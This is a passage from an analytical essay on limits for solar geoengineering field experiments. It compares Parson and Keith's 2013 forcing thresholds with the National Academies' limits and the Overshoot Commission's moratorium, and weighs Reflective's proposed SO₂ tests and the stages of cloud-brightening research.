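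In 2014 the exact limit hardly mattered, because any value between 3×10⁻⁶ and 2×10⁻⁴ W/m² would have allowed the same six tests and blocked the same three. Reflective has since proposed 10-tonne releases of SO₂, each of which would cause roughly 1×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ W/m². These releases are so close to the limit that changing it by a factor of two or three could now determine whether they are allowed.

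The workshop was not an independent check on the limit. Keith, who had proposed the limit a year earlier and was developing SCoPEx, attended, as did Morgan. The list also collects individual researchers' ideas, as Keith and colleagues acknowledge, and does not start from agreed scientific priorities, so it is better evidence of which experiments researchers would like to do than of which ones are scientifically necessary.

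### Comparisons with everyday activities

Keith and colleagues compare their smallest experiments with a single airliner flight. That comparison seems right for SCoPEx, but it doesn't apply to a test just under the limit, which would be nearly 7,000 times as large.

The contrails from all the world's air traffic cause a forcing of very roughly 0.05 W/m², and airlines make around 40 million flights a year, so each flight contributes a little over 10⁻⁹ W/m² on average. By this crude estimate, the lower limit corresponds to roughly 800 flights, which is less than 1% of the traffic on an ordinary day.

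Ships are a closer match for cloud tests. The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), an expert committee's report on solar geoengineering research, gives the example of a typical ship track that changes reflectivity by more than 15% over 2,500 km² for six hours. If this means that the clouds reflect an extra 15% of the incoming sunlight, the local forcing is about 50 to 100 W/m² and the global annual mean is 2×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁷ W/m². One ship leaving such a track for a whole day would roughly reach the lower limit, yet shipowners do not have to register their tracks as climate experiments.

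The committee itself preferred to compare masses. Aircraft with mechanical trouble dump up to 53,000 kg of fuel at a time (a figure it took from Wikipedia), and Americans used more than 100 million kg of fireworks in 2017. These comparisons are weaker, partly because firework smoke clears far sooner than stratospheric sulphate. People also accept fuel dumping because it helps aircraft land safely, which doesn't show that it is harmless.

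Parson and Keith's claim about everyday activities therefore holds for climate effects if the comparison is with a ship's day at sea or several hundred flights. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021), a post on an environmental law blog, similarly calls the proposed experiments tiny in both physical scale and strength, and Keith says in Atmos' *Shady Science* that he sees few environmental risks in current proposals. Most of those proposals, however, were far below the limit. A test with a new material could also stay under the limit yet have no everyday equivalent, since airliners do not release calcite or coated silica into the stratosphere.

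### Purpose and concealment

Purpose is often all that separates a small test from ordinary atmospheric science. Futerman, Janssens and colleagues (2022) found that uncontroversial environmental experiments can produce much the same knowledge as dedicated geoengineering experiments. Sorting experiments by declared intent also gives odd results. SRM360 notes that by this standard, the Russian releases of 2008 to 2010 were the first outdoor experiments, while the more relevant E-PEACE study would not count.

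The claim is less convincing for equipment tests. The workshop list includes trials of a sea-salt sprayer and of a balloon system for delivering material to high altitude. A working sprayer brings deployment closer in a way that measuring a cargo ship's exhaust does not. Parson and Keith accepted that society has a legitimate interest in even tiny tests that help develop such a capability. Some critics go further and hold that a test's purpose matters whatever its size.

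Morgan and Ricke argued that a rule requiring prior approval for small geoengineering tests would probably be unenforceable, because judging intent is "often impossible". American law suggests that this is too strong, since the Weather Modification Reporting Act already relies on intent. It applies to activity "performed with the intention of producing artificial changes" in the atmosphere, and the National Academies expect it to cover some geoengineering field experiments. But the act requires only a report, not a permit, so researchers gain little by hiding a test's purpose and would have more reason to hide it under a stricter rule.

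Openness already seems to make experiments harder to carry out. Talati observes that publicly visible experiments have met strong pushback and some have been cancelled, while similar efforts advance in less visible settings. This supports Parson and Keith's worry about concealment, but it also raises a difficulty for one of their own conditions, a public registry with advance notice. Only geoengineering researchers would have to register. A shipping company that accidentally brightened a cloud in the same way would not, and a researcher who feared publicity could describe the test as cloud physics.

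A lower limit therefore gives researchers less reason for concealment, but it is still necessary to decide which experiments count as geoengineering. Keith and colleagues warned researchers against "dual-badging", or obscuring the true intent of a test that also serves ordinary climate science. The Issues in Science and Technology article lists several hard cases, including high-altitude aircraft that could carry particles but also have unrelated uses, and studies of volcanic eruptions, soot or industrial sulphur dioxide. A registry of every deliberate release of material in atmospheric research, whatever the subject, could avoid the problem and would require only a short additional form from most teams.

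### How much regulation a small test needs

Parson and Keith inferred that because the physical effects are small, the extra burden of oversight should be modest. The National Academies agreed that outdoor tests could have much smaller effects than many things people freely do, but recommended considerably more oversight. Under their proposal, every experiment that released material would need an impact assessment and a permit. Reviewers would decide case by case, considering the test's relevance to open questions, its expected benefits and its timing. They would also consider local effects, because a cloud test with negligible global forcing might still expose a sensitive ecosystem to too much salt.

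Regulators in other fields face a similar choice between general and specific permits. With a general permit, an agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, which takes more work at the start but lets many people use the permit with little effort. With specific permits, each applicant needs separate approval. The National Academies consider specific permits better suited to activities whose risks are significant or vary a lot, and they suggest that different types of experiment might need different systems or qualify for exemption.

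A forcing limit keeps each experiment's risk to the global climate small, but the local and chemical risks still depend on the site and the material. A sensible compromise would be to issue a general permit for small amounts of familiar substances at sites that regulators have already assessed, and to require individual applications for everything else. This would keep the regulatory burden low for many of the tests Parson and Keith had in mind.

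Modest rules may not be enough to earn public confidence. SPICE, a British project, suspended its field trial after concerns about patents on the technology. SCoPEx's independent advisory committee required the team to identify financial conflicts of interest and publish a review of the project's scientific merit. These requirements went beyond Parson and Keith's conditions, and the team planned to release only about 1 kg of calcium carbonate. The team still cancelled its launch in 2021, partly because of opposition from the Indigenous Sámi people, according to Atmos.

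People may not see a test as harmless just because it is small. In American surveys in the early 1990s and almost two decades later, more than 10% of respondents thought the space programme was or might be a cause of climate change. Morgan and Ricke cited these results as a reason to expect that some people would blame field tests for unusual weather. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many US state legislatures have since considered bills to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research.

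This history does not refute Parson and Keith, because the SPICE and SCoPEx teams planned their tests without the moratorium on large experiments that Parson and Keith hoped would reassure people. But it does suggest that a size limit would need to come with rules on matters other than size, such as patents. Morgan, Gottlieb and Nordhaus proposed that federal research agreements restrict private patent rights in this field, and pointed out that the US Department of Energy had already controlled the ownership of inventions in uranium enrichment.

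### The National Academies' limits

In their chapter on the research agenda, the National Academies also recommended "limiting the overall amount of material emitted per experiment to 1,000 kg" and the worldwide total to 10,000 kg a year. Each experiment would also have to change the global average temperature by no more than 100 nanokelvin, or a ten-millionth of a degree, and all experiments together by no more than a millionth of a degree.

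| | Parson and Keith (2013) | National Academies (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for one experiment | about 10⁻⁶ W/m² | 1,000 kg and 100 nanokelvin |
| Limit for all experiments | none given | 10,000 kg a year and 1,000 nanokelvin |
| Largest single release of stratospheric SO₂ | roughly 3 to 10 tonnes | 1 tonne |
| Below the limit | may proceed under modest rules | eligible for case-by-case approval |
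| Above the limit | no rule until the upper limit | barred until a review sets new limits |

The National Academies meant their limits to be conservative. The committee added worldwide totals because several countries could each stay within the limit for single experiments and still have a larger effect together. It assumed that researchers would rarely run more than ten experiments a year, and left a wide margin in case some teams did not disclose theirs. It also wanted the limits reviewed within five years of the start of a research programme.

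For stratospheric SO₂, the 2021 mass limit is roughly three to ten times stricter than the 2013 limit. It also agrees well with the temperature limit, since one tonne would cool the planet by 100 nanokelvin at Reflective's estimate of 0.1 °C per million tonnes. SCoPEx would pass easily. One of Reflective's 10-tonne releases, a borderline case under the 2013 limit, would be ten times the 2021 limit and would use up the whole world's allowance for the year.

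The temperature limit can be read in two ways. The committee applied it over 100 years to put short-lived sea salt and longer-lived sulphate on the same scale, but gave the six-hour ship track as an example of a test at the limit. At about half a degree of cooling per W/m², the track's annual-mean forcing corresponds to roughly 100 to 200 nanokelvin. Averaged over a century, the cooling would be only 1 or 2 nanokelvin, so the track is at the limit only without the averaging. A regulator would have to choose between these readings, which differ by a factor of 100.

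The committee also described 100 nanokelvin as a hundredth of the smallest detectable change in global temperature, which would make a change of 0.00001 °C detectable. But Reflective expects a 25,000-tonne test to cause 0.0025 °C of cooling, which is 250 times larger and would still be too small to distinguish from natural variability. The safety margin is therefore much wider than a factor of 100.

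The mass limit restricts sea salt the most, though it is one of the most benign materials proposed. The sprayer Latham and colleagues envisioned would emit nearly 9 tonnes of salt a day and reach the 1,000 kg limit in under three hours. Using it to make the committee's six-hour ship track would meet the temperature limit but release more than twice the permitted mass. The Alameda project could have released up to 100 tons of salt a year, about nine times the permitted worldwide total, with almost no effect on the climate. Regulators could fix this by giving sea salt a much higher mass limit and checking local salinity separately.

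## The upper limit: experiments large enough to bar

Parson and Keith proposed a moratorium on any solar geoengineering experiment or deployment with a global annual-mean forcing above about 10⁻² W/m², which is 10,000 times the lower limit. Scientists would declare that interventions this large serve no present scientific purpose and commit not to carry them out. Governments would declare them imprudent and promise not to conduct, fund or allow them.

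Parson and Keith proposed setting the limit at about the point where the global climate's response becomes barely detectable. In *Climate engineering*, a Legal Planet blog post that accompanied the proposal, Parson explained that this limit was about a hundredth of the forcing from human activities at the time, and about the smallest forcing that a decade or so of climate monitoring could detect.

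The figure of one hundredth is imprecise. By 2025 the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases was about 360 times the limit, though air pollution offsets part of that forcing. The comparison shows only that the limit is small, and a limit of 0.1 or 0.001 W/m² would also look small. Detectability could in principle justify one particular number, so it is the more important justification to examine.

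### Detecting a hundredth of a watt

Reflecting 0.01 W/m² of sunlight would eventually cool the Earth by about 0.008 °C, scaling from the climate model in *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011), which eventually warms by 3 °C when carbon dioxide doubles (a forcing of 3.7 W/m²). Because the oceans respond slowly, the cooling would be about 0.006 °C after several decades and 0.002 °C over the few years that an experiment might last.

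Average global temperature varies naturally by about 0.1 °C from one year to the next. Averaging over ten years would reduce this variation to about 0.03 °C if the years were independent, which is still four times the full eventual cooling of 0.008 °C. Greenhouse warming raises the temperature by that much in less than half a year.

MacMynowski and colleagues looked for a way around this problem. They made the sunlight in their model rise and fall in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years, in twelve runs of 500 years each, and measured the changes in temperature and rainfall that followed the same rhythm. A real test could switch the reflection on and off in a similar way, which would make its effect easier to separate from gradual warming. For global temperature and a four-year cycle, their results give

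relative error = 1 ÷ (0.83 × forcing × √years)

where the forcing is in W/m² and the relative error is the standard error of the estimated response divided by the response itself. A test at 1 W/m² would therefore need about 20 years to measure the response to within roughly 25%.

If a change counts as detected with 95% confidence once it reaches 1.65 times its standard error, a ten-year test needs a forcing of about 0.6 W/m². Halving the forcing quadruples the time needed, so a test at 0.01 W/m² would take about 40,000 years.

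A smaller experiment is enough if researchers only want to rule out an unexpectedly strong response. A decade at 0.4 W/m² would show, with 90% confidence, that the response to 3.7 W/m² was no more than 1.5 °C above the estimate. This margin is inversely proportional to the forcing, so a decade at 0.01 W/m² would leave a margin of 60 °C, which is too large to be useful.

Satellites can measure reflected sunlight directly, but they detect interventions little better than measurements of the climate's response do. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) added artificial increases in reflectivity to twelve years of satellite records and checked how often a standard statistical test detected them. Even with five years of earlier data for comparison, the test could reliably detect an abrupt worldwide change within a year only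 if the change was at least about 0.7 W/m².

| What researchers want to find | Time | Global mean forcing needed (W/m²) | Relative to the upper limit | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any change in global temperature | 10 years | 0.6 | 60 times | calculated from MacMynowski and colleagues |
| A cap on how strong the response could be | 10 years | 0.4 | 40 times | MacMynowski and colleagues |
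| The temperature response to within about 25% | 20 years | 1 | 100 times | MacMynowski and colleagues |
| A worldwide increase in reflected sunlight | 1 year | 0.7 | 70 times | Seidel and colleagues |
| An increase over one patch of ocean about 100 km wide | 1 year | 0.0003 | 0.03 times | calculated from Seidel and colleagues |

Volcanic eruptions support the same conclusion. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors noted that Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 put about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of SO₂ into the stratosphere without a climate response that scientists could distinguish from the weather. Each released at least 15 times the mass that corresponds to the upper limit. The comparison is only rough because both volcanoes are fairly far north, where particles fall out sooner.

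The estimates by MacMynowski and colleagues somewhat overstate the time needed for detection. Researchers could detect the change sooner by looking for its expected geographical pattern, as they do when they attribute warming to greenhouse gases. But to detect 0.01 W/m² within a decade, such methods would have to improve the signal-to-noise ratio about sixtyfold. Parson's claim about detection was almost certainly wrong, and by a wide margin. Keith had co-written the 2011 study, but the 2013 proposal contains no calculation that connects that study's results to the figure of 10⁻².

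### Stricter than its own rationale

The upper limit is therefore about 60 times stricter than its stated rationale requires. A literal "barely detectable" limit would be about 0.6 W/m². Reaching that would take roughly 2 to 6 million tonnes of SO₂ a year, and sustaining it would eventually cool the planet by about half a degree. That is half the cooling in the Royal Society's example of a deployment, and few people would accept a limit that high for research.

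The number itself is easier to defend. A summary table in the 2013 proposal describes the limit slightly differently, as a "nondetectable global climate signal", and 0.01 W/m² certainly fits that description, though 0.1 would too. The strict limit also restricted little research at the time. Of the experiments on the 2014 Harvard workshop's list, any limit between 0.0024 and 0.5 W/m² would have barred only the test of the global climate response. Reflective's more recent 25,000-tonne proposal is also below the limit, but closer to it.

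Detectability would also make a poor legal definition because it depends on the instruments and on where people look. A better satellite would lower the limit, while a gap in the satellite record, which Seidel and colleagues warn would hamper detection, would raise it. Satellites could detect a year-long change over a small patch of ocean at a thirtieth of the upper limit (last row of the table).

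An undetectable effect may still be harmful. MacMynowski and colleagues found that even at 1 W/m², it would take more than 50 years to detect the change in local temperature over most of the planet, and longer for rainfall. If a country suffered a drought during such a test, neither the country nor the researchers could show whether the test had caused it. At 0.01 W/m², the expected changes are a hundred times smaller, so serious damage is much less likely, but a dispute over a particular drought would be even harder to settle.

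### The bargain

Parson described the two limits as a potential bargain. Supporters of research would get permission for small, low-risk tests under modest extra rules, and opponents would get a moratorium on large interventions.

Parson and Keith thought the moratorium would be worth something to opponents, even though the exchange appears to favor researchers. Researchers would give up tests that hardly anyone wanted to run soon, while opponents would have to accept tests they were trying to stop. They reasoned that many opponents fear small tests could grow step by step into deployment without anyone having decided to deploy. A public promise by governments to stay below a fixed size would make that harder.

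Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, give two reasons to bar interventions that nobody is planning. First, public worries go beyond the direct environmental risks, and a moratorium might calm them enough for small tests to go ahead. Second, governments might make bad decisions later, such as neglecting emission cuts because they expect to rely on geoengineering, or panicking during a climate disaster and deploying an untested method. Institutions that grow up around the research might also press for more of it.

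Herzog and Parson find the strongest versions of this last argument, known as lock-in, unconvincing because states would make the main decisions and there will probably never be a private market in global cooling. They still think the milder versions justify precautions, such as fixed points at which a research programme ends unless someone decides to continue it.

The moratorium would reassure opponents only if they expected governments to keep to it. Parson acknowledged in the Legal Planet post that nothing in the proposal would compel a government to take part. A breach might also be hard to prove from its effect on the Earth's energy balance. A worldwide change of less than about 0.7 W/m² would probably not be detected within a year, so a secret programme could exceed the limit many times over without being detected this way. Other countries would be more likely to notice the aircraft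 or the particles, which satellites can track in much smaller amounts.

Some opponents would not accept the exchange on any terms. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a geoengineering moratorium, and the strictest would suspend even the smallest field experiments. Supporters of the strictest proposals would give up their main demand if they agreed to Parson and Keith's lower limit.

### Firm but temporary

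Parson and Keith rejected a permanent, unconditional ban because the world might one day need global geoengineering. But they wanted the moratorium to be long and firm enough to convince people that small tests would not gradually lead to deployment. They left its length and the conditions for ending it to negotiations, which they expected to be delicate.

A moratorium can end on a fixed date, after an outside event such as warming beyond a certain temperature, by a vote, or by some combination of these. Herzog and Parson suggest an initial term of perhaps ten years for solar geoengineering, long enough for early research to make progress. Governments could then extend it on terms that reflect what they had learned. Scientists would advise on the risks, but the larger the proposed interventions, the more the decision would need political legitimacy.

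A moratorium that ends on a set date alone may expire before anyone knows enough. A temperature trigger is worse because it would lift the moratorium during a crisis, when governments are most likely to act hastily. Under the moratorium on mining in Antarctica, a proposal to end the ban starts a further five-year delay, during which countries can negotiate new rules. A similar safeguard would suit solar geoengineering, though governments facing severe climate damage might be unwilling to wait five years.

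### Whether anyone can test the climate response

The most natural condition for ending the moratorium is that scientists have learned enough about the effects. In their 2010 article, Robock and his co-authors argued that nobody can test stratospheric injection without implementing it at full scale. If they are right, that condition would be very hard to meet.

Part of their argument concerns how the particles grow. An aircraft can release gas into clean stratospheric air, and researchers can watch droplets form over the first minutes or hours. In a deployment, however, new gas would keep adding to existing droplets. To study that growth, researchers would have to inject gas into an existing cloud of droplets, and they could not confine that cloud to one place.

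In models, injecting 5 million tonnes of SO₂ a year, equivalent to one Pinatubo eruption every four years, lowered the planet's average temperature but also reduced summer rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. With much less SO₂, natural variability would hide any effect on the monsoon. Moving the test to the Arctic would not avoid these problems, since Arctic injections in models still caused cooling as far south as 30°N and weakened monsoons. A large test would also be hard to end, because a sudden stop would cause rapid warming and the industries involved would lobby to continue.

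Naomi Klein took up this argument in her Nation article *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*. She writes that small tests can show whether a hose or an aircraft is better for delivering sulphur, but not how sulphur sprayed in the Arctic would affect rain in southern India. She quotes Martin Bunzl, a philosopher and one of Robock's co-authors, who says that doctors can test a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk, but that nobody can seal off part of the atmosphere to test geoengineering.

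MacMynowski and colleagues, writing partly in reply, found that global temperature in their model responds almost in proportion to the forcing, so a test well below full strength would provide useful information. They agreed that accurate results could take decades and that a short test could not reveal slow effects such as changes in ocean circulation. A short test could also give misleading results. When sunlight in the model varied on a two-year cycle, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global temperature change as it did under slow forcing. They advised against such short cycles, but extrapolating from any brief test to a long deployment would require a model.

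The two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. At the published conversion factors, 5 million tonnes of SO₂ a year produces a forcing of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 W/m², close to the 0.4 to 1 W/m² that MacMynowski and colleagues considered. They mostly dispute whether to call an intervention of that size a test. MacMynowski and colleagues conceded that "sub-scale deployment" would be accurate. Under either name, it would be at least 40 times larger than the upper limit.

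Another reply is that small tests are meant to answer different questions. Robock and his co-authors accepted that researchers can study the initial production of droplets on a small scale. The US National Research Council's report *Climate Intervention* (2015) calls for a staged series of laboratory and very small field experiments, because models can contain errors or omissions. As the forcing grows, the main problem eventually becomes distinguishing the climate's response from natural variation. *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (Robock, MacMartin and colleagues, 2013) cautions that even small experiments would carry some risk, and examines what researchers can learn from volcanic eruptions and ship tracks instead.

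Process tests are useful mainly because they can rule a method out. If the particles clump together or destroy more ozone than expected, governments may reject the method without learning how it would affect the monsoon. But good results would not show that the method was safe to deploy, because the behaviour of droplets in a plume reveals little about rainfall in India. The vaccine comparison fairly describes that last step, but it leaves out the laboratory work that comes before human trials.

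If Robock and his co-authors are right, an upper limit of 0.01 W/m² blocks no useful test of the climate response short of deployment itself. Governments also could not get proof that deployment is safe before ending the moratorium, and would have to decide using models, volcanic eruptions and small tests. If MacMynowski and colleagues are right, the moratorium does block informative tests. They warned that without tests decades before 2050, governments might have to decide about deployment then with too little information.

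Neither view supports raising the limit slightly, because a limit of 0.05 or 0.1 W/m² would still block every informative test of the climate response and would reassure opponents less.

### What kind of moratorium this is

Herzog and Parson studied twelve past moratoria and sorted them by purpose. A risk-management moratorium suspends a poorly understood and possibly dangerous activity while people study the risks and develop controls. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who consider the activity wrong in itself. A bargaining moratorium stops negotiating parties from doing things that tempt each of them but could wreck an agreement.

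Parson and Keith's proposal looks most like a risk-management moratorium, because it bars interventions large enough to be dangerous and permits the small tests needed to study the danger. A successful precedent is the pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists supported the pause, sorted their experiments by expected risk and adapted familiar laboratory containment methods to each level of risk. Many experiments then resumed under cautious guidelines, which the authorities later relaxed.

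That precedent is an imperfect fit for solar geoengineering. Biologists could improve containment without doing the suspended experiments, whereas some of the risks of solar geoengineering might appear only above the limit. Risk-management moratoria also usually stop something that is spreading quickly, but nobody was carrying out interventions above 0.01 W/m² in 2013.

Despite the word "bargain", the proposal is only partly a bargaining moratorium. A clear example of that type is the Antarctic Treaty, under which states keep their old territorial claims but cannot make new ones while the treaty is in force. Parson and Keith's bargain is instead between researchers and their opponents. They also hoped early cooperation would prevent later rivalry among governments, but a moratorium designed for that purpose would have to cover provocative acts of any size, including those a limit in W/m²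 would miss, such as a small secret programme or a declaration that one country has the right to cool the planet alone.

The bargain offers little to people who think that deliberately altering the climate is wrong in itself, because evidence of low risk would not answer their objection. Such conflicts can last a long time. The dispute over the moratorium on commercial whaling has continued even though the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee has repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risking extinction. Herzog and Parson expect principled opposition to geoengineering to lose influence as climate damage grows. That is a guess about politics, and the many recent bills in US state legislatures against outdoor research are a reason to doubt that opposition in general will fade soon.

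Reassurance therefore seems to be the proposal's main purpose. Herzog and Parson come close to this view when they write that a moratorium meant to placate public concern would count as risk management only if the risks included bad political decisions as well as environmental damage. To address those political risks, they suggest lowering the upper limit and leaving the lower one unchanged, though they give no new figure. A lower figure would probably reassure more people, but it would also start to block tests that researchers want to run.

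### The Overshoot Commission's moratorium

The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of twelve public figures including former heads of government and ministers, considered what to do if warming exceeds 1.5 °C. Its later proposal, *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023), recommends that countries adopt a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments, but sets no numerical limit. The moratorium would apply to "any intervention with risk of significant transboundary harm", regardless of its location, form or purpose, or who carries it out.

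In Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering*, Parson, who advised the Commission's secretariat, explains that the wording draws on a principle of international law that states must not let activities under their control harm other states, or areas such as the high seas and Antarctica. The principle goes back to a 1941 arbitration over the Trail Smelter, a Canadian metal works whose fumes had damaged land in the United States. Parson stresses that the threshold is high, because the harm must be both material and significant. A merely detectable effect across a border would not be enough. He adds that what counts as detectable changes as instruments improve, which is a good reason to abandon the basis that he and Keith had given ten years earlier.

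A harm test can bar experiments that a limit on global average forcing would allow, such as a month of strong dimming over an area the size of Spain. But a thin worldwide layer causing 0.02 W/m² of forcing would exceed Parson and Keith's upper limit, while under a harm test a government could argue that less than two hundredths of a degree of cooling would harm no one.

The harm test is also harder to apply. Researchers can estimate the forcing of a planned experiment, but judging whether it risks significant harm requires predicting effects that scientists may dispute. Each government would adopt the moratorium voluntarily and apply it to its own activities, so the government that wanted to go ahead could be the first to judge the risk. Adding a numerical limit to the harm test would leave that government less room to decide in its own favour.

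The Commission set no end date for the moratorium. The Paris Peace Forum, which hosted the Commission, describes it as lasting until there is clearer understanding and international governance. Parson names nearly the same two conditions and thinks nobody could specify them precisely in advance. If Robock and his co-authors are right, governments could judge the first condition met only by accepting considerable uncertainty about the climate response.

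Like Parson and Keith, the Commission paired its moratorium with support for research. It would allow outdoor experiments only in countries with effective environmental regulation, and it opposed research led by for-profit firms or funded by fossil fuel interests. Climate Analytics (2023) found the call for a moratorium sensible, but objected that the Commission appeared to encourage "moratorium-busting" tests and asked whether the Commission's report was a Trojan horse. Small tests would not breach the moratorium as the Commission defined it, so the objection makes sense only if a moratorium should cover small outdoor tests too. Parson and Keith's bargain depends on opponents giving up that demand.

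## The range between the two limits

Parson and Keith's two limits are a factor of 10,000 apart, and their proposal has no rules for the range between them. They admitted that leaving this gap let them avoid "the hard governance issues". They thought the smallest and largest interventions needed attention most urgently. They also expected intermediate tests to add little scientific value, so nobody was likely to attempt one soon, even without a moratorium.

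Hamilton (2013), a professor of public ethics, objected in *Geoengineering* that Parson and Keith had offered no support for treating only the two extremes as urgent. This is slightly unfair, since they gave a reason, though no evidence for it. Hamilton also warned that projects could each stay below a threshold and still have a large combined effect. Hamilton meant political effects, but physical effects also add up, fastest in the intermediate range. Ten tests at a tenth of the upper limit would together reach that limit, compared with 10,000 tests at the lower limit. Parson and Keith set no limit on the combined size of all experiments.

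Parson and Keith wrote their conditions, such as advance registration and full disclosure of results, for tests below the lower limit. Read literally, this means a team planning a test 5,000 times larger would have fewer duties than a team releasing a few kilograms. They can't have intended this, and applying the same conditions to every larger test would easily fix it. Deciding what else to require is harder, and depends partly on whether tests between the two limits are worth doing.

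Keith's own 2014 workshop soon cast doubt on that expectation. Its list included two tests in the intermediate range, the regional sulphate test and the cloud-brightening test with several ships. Keith and colleagues describe a sulphate test in which about five aircraft would spend a few days creating a patch of particles 1,000 km across and a few kilometres deep. Researchers would then check how well models predict mixing, particle growth, ozone chemistry and the effect of the particles' heating on winds. A test with a kilogram of material can examine some of these processes one at a time, but not how they interact across a region.

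The several-ship test would measure how clouds respond in many kinds of weather, and whether clouds outside the sprayed area change in ways that cancel the effect. Nobody proposed it at the workshop. Keith and colleagues took it from earlier literature, partly to fill a gap in the range of sizes. The 2014 list therefore shows that researchers could think of uses for intermediate tests, but is weaker evidence that they considered those tests important.

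### Reflective's two stratospheric tests

The smaller test in Reflective's more recent, more detailed proposals would run for at least two field seasons, with one or two releases of about 10 tonnes of SO₂ in each. A modified aircraft would release the SO₂, and a second, instrumented aircraft would sample the plume for two to four weeks, with help from balloons and a chase plane. Measurements would show how quickly new particles form in the first week and how quickly particles collide and merge after that. A second release in the same season would test whether the results hold in different weather.

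Reflective estimates that one release would change ozone 1/30,000 as much as the eruption of La Soufrière did, and would change acidity by less than a millionth of a pH unit. It also compares the 10 tonnes with aviation's SO₂ emissions, which are more than 50 times as large every day. The volcano is the better comparison, because most of aviation's SO₂ is emitted at lower altitudes and lasts a much shorter time.

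The larger test would release about 250 tonnes a day for roughly 100 days, or 25,000 tonnes in all. Reflective explains that its purpose is to follow the particles until they fall out, which the smaller test is too short to do. Researchers would also sample individual plumes again to find out whether fewer new particles form when the air already contains many. The test would take about a year at high latitude and low altitude, where the particles fall out quickly, and about two years at lower latitudes and higher altitudes.

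At 0.1 to 0.3 W/m² per million tonnes, the two tests compare with the 2013 limits as follows:

| Release | Global annual-mean forcing (W/m²) | Relative to the lower limit | Relative to the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 10-tonne release | 1×10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 times | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Two 10-tonne releases in a season | 2×10⁻⁶ to 6×10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 times | 0.02% to 0.06% |
| 25,000 tonnes over a season | 2.5×10⁻³ to 7.5×10⁻³ | 2,500 to 7,500 times | 25% to 75% |

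The smaller test is therefore at or just above the bottom of the intermediate range, and the larger one is near the top. A release at high latitude would probably cause less forcing than the table gives. But two teams running the larger test in the same year, one in each hemisphere, could together exceed the upper limit.

### How much the tests would teach

Reflective estimates that the small tests would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty in cooling per tonne and the large ones up to two-thirds, but these two figures are less comparable than they look.

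Reflective started with four climate models that simulate a large deployment. They give 0.10 to 0.12 °C of cooling for each million tonnes of SO₂ a year. Much of this close agreement is a coincidence, because the models in which a tonne of SO₂ blocks the most light are also the ones whose temperature responds least to blocked light. Reflective saw little physical reason for this pattern, so it combined each model's value for blocked light with every model's temperature response. The sixteen combinations give a wider range of 0.07 to 0.17 °C, which means 1 °C of cooling would take between 6 and 14 million tonnes a year.

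Particle size accounts for about 40% of the total variance. To estimate how much of this share a one-month test could settle, Reflective used 180 simulations of the Pinatubo eruption in a single model, each with different settings for how particles behave. About 20% of the variation in blocked light after a year came from processes that affect the smaller particles, which the test should measure well. The other 80% came from processes that affect particles with a radius above about 0.2 micrometres. Reflective assumed that the test would settle half of this 80%. Together, the two parts make up 60% of the variance due to particle size, or about a quarter (24%) of the total variance.

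Reflective says the assumption of one half is a subjective estimate by its science team. If the plume thinned too fast for anyone to count the larger particles, the small test would settle only 20% of 40%, or 8%.

For the larger test, Reflective compared two sets of simulations from the same three models. When the models injected SO₂, their cooling estimates ranged from 0.06 to 0.12 °C per million tonnes. When they all dimmed the Sun by the same pattern, which removes any differences in how they simulate particles, the equivalent range was 0.07 to 0.09 °C, two-thirds narrower. Reflective treats this reduction as an upper bound, partly because the models injected SO₂ at the equator, where they differ most in where the particles go.

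The quarter is a share of the variance, but the two-thirds is a share of the range's width, and removing 24% of the variance narrows the range by only about 13%. Measured by width, the larger test would therefore narrow the range up to five times as much as the smaller one. However, Reflective's first method gives a smaller reduction for the larger test. It attributes 46% of the variance to uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to blocked light, which the test would mostly not resolve. Removing the other 54% would narrow the range by about a third.

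If the middle of the range stayed at 0.12 °C, a successful small test would narrow the estimate of the SO₂ needed for 1 °C of cooling from 6–14 million tonnes a year to about 6–13 million. The large test would narrow it to roughly 7–10 million at best, or 7–11 million by the less favourable method. These improvements would be useful to anyone planning a deployment, but they would add little to knowledge of rainfall or other regional effects.

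The small test seems more useful for checking the models than for narrowing the range of their estimates. Reflective warns that the true uncertainty is probably larger than the spread between models, because they may all lack the same important process. A 10-tonne release could reveal such a process, and the estimated range would then need to be wider. Reflective says the larger test might not go ahead if the small one showed that models had overestimated the cooling from sulphate.

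Parson and Keith therefore seem to have been wrong to expect little scientific value from tests at the top of the intermediate range, at least if the question is how much cooling a tonne of SO₂ provides. Their prediction that nobody would soon attempt such tests has been more accurate. None of the stratospheric releases in SRM360's overview comes close to even 10 tonnes.

### Six stages of cloud brightening

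Marine cloud brightening researchers have a different reason to want larger tests. The effect of a spray depends on the weather, so successful tests over a few afternoons would not show the average effect.

In *Defining Scales of Field Studies and Experiments to Assess Marine Cloud Brightening*, Doherty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) divide field research into six stages. Like Parson and Keith, they define an experiment's scale by its spatial extent, duration and effect on the energy balance, but they use these quantities to describe a sequence of experiments. SilverLining summarises what each stage involves. The forcing figures in the last column are rough calculations, not estimates by Doherty and colleagues.

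| Stage | What researchers would study | Rough global annual-mean forcing (W/m²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Salt particles within a few hundred metres of the sprayer | close to zero |
| II | The plume over a few kilometres, before it mixes into clouds | close to zero |
| III | One track in the clouds, lasting a few hours | 1×10⁻⁷ to 3×10⁻⁷ per run |
| IV | Several plumes at once, and how they interact | up to about 10⁻⁶ per run |
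| V | One track kept up for weeks or months | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
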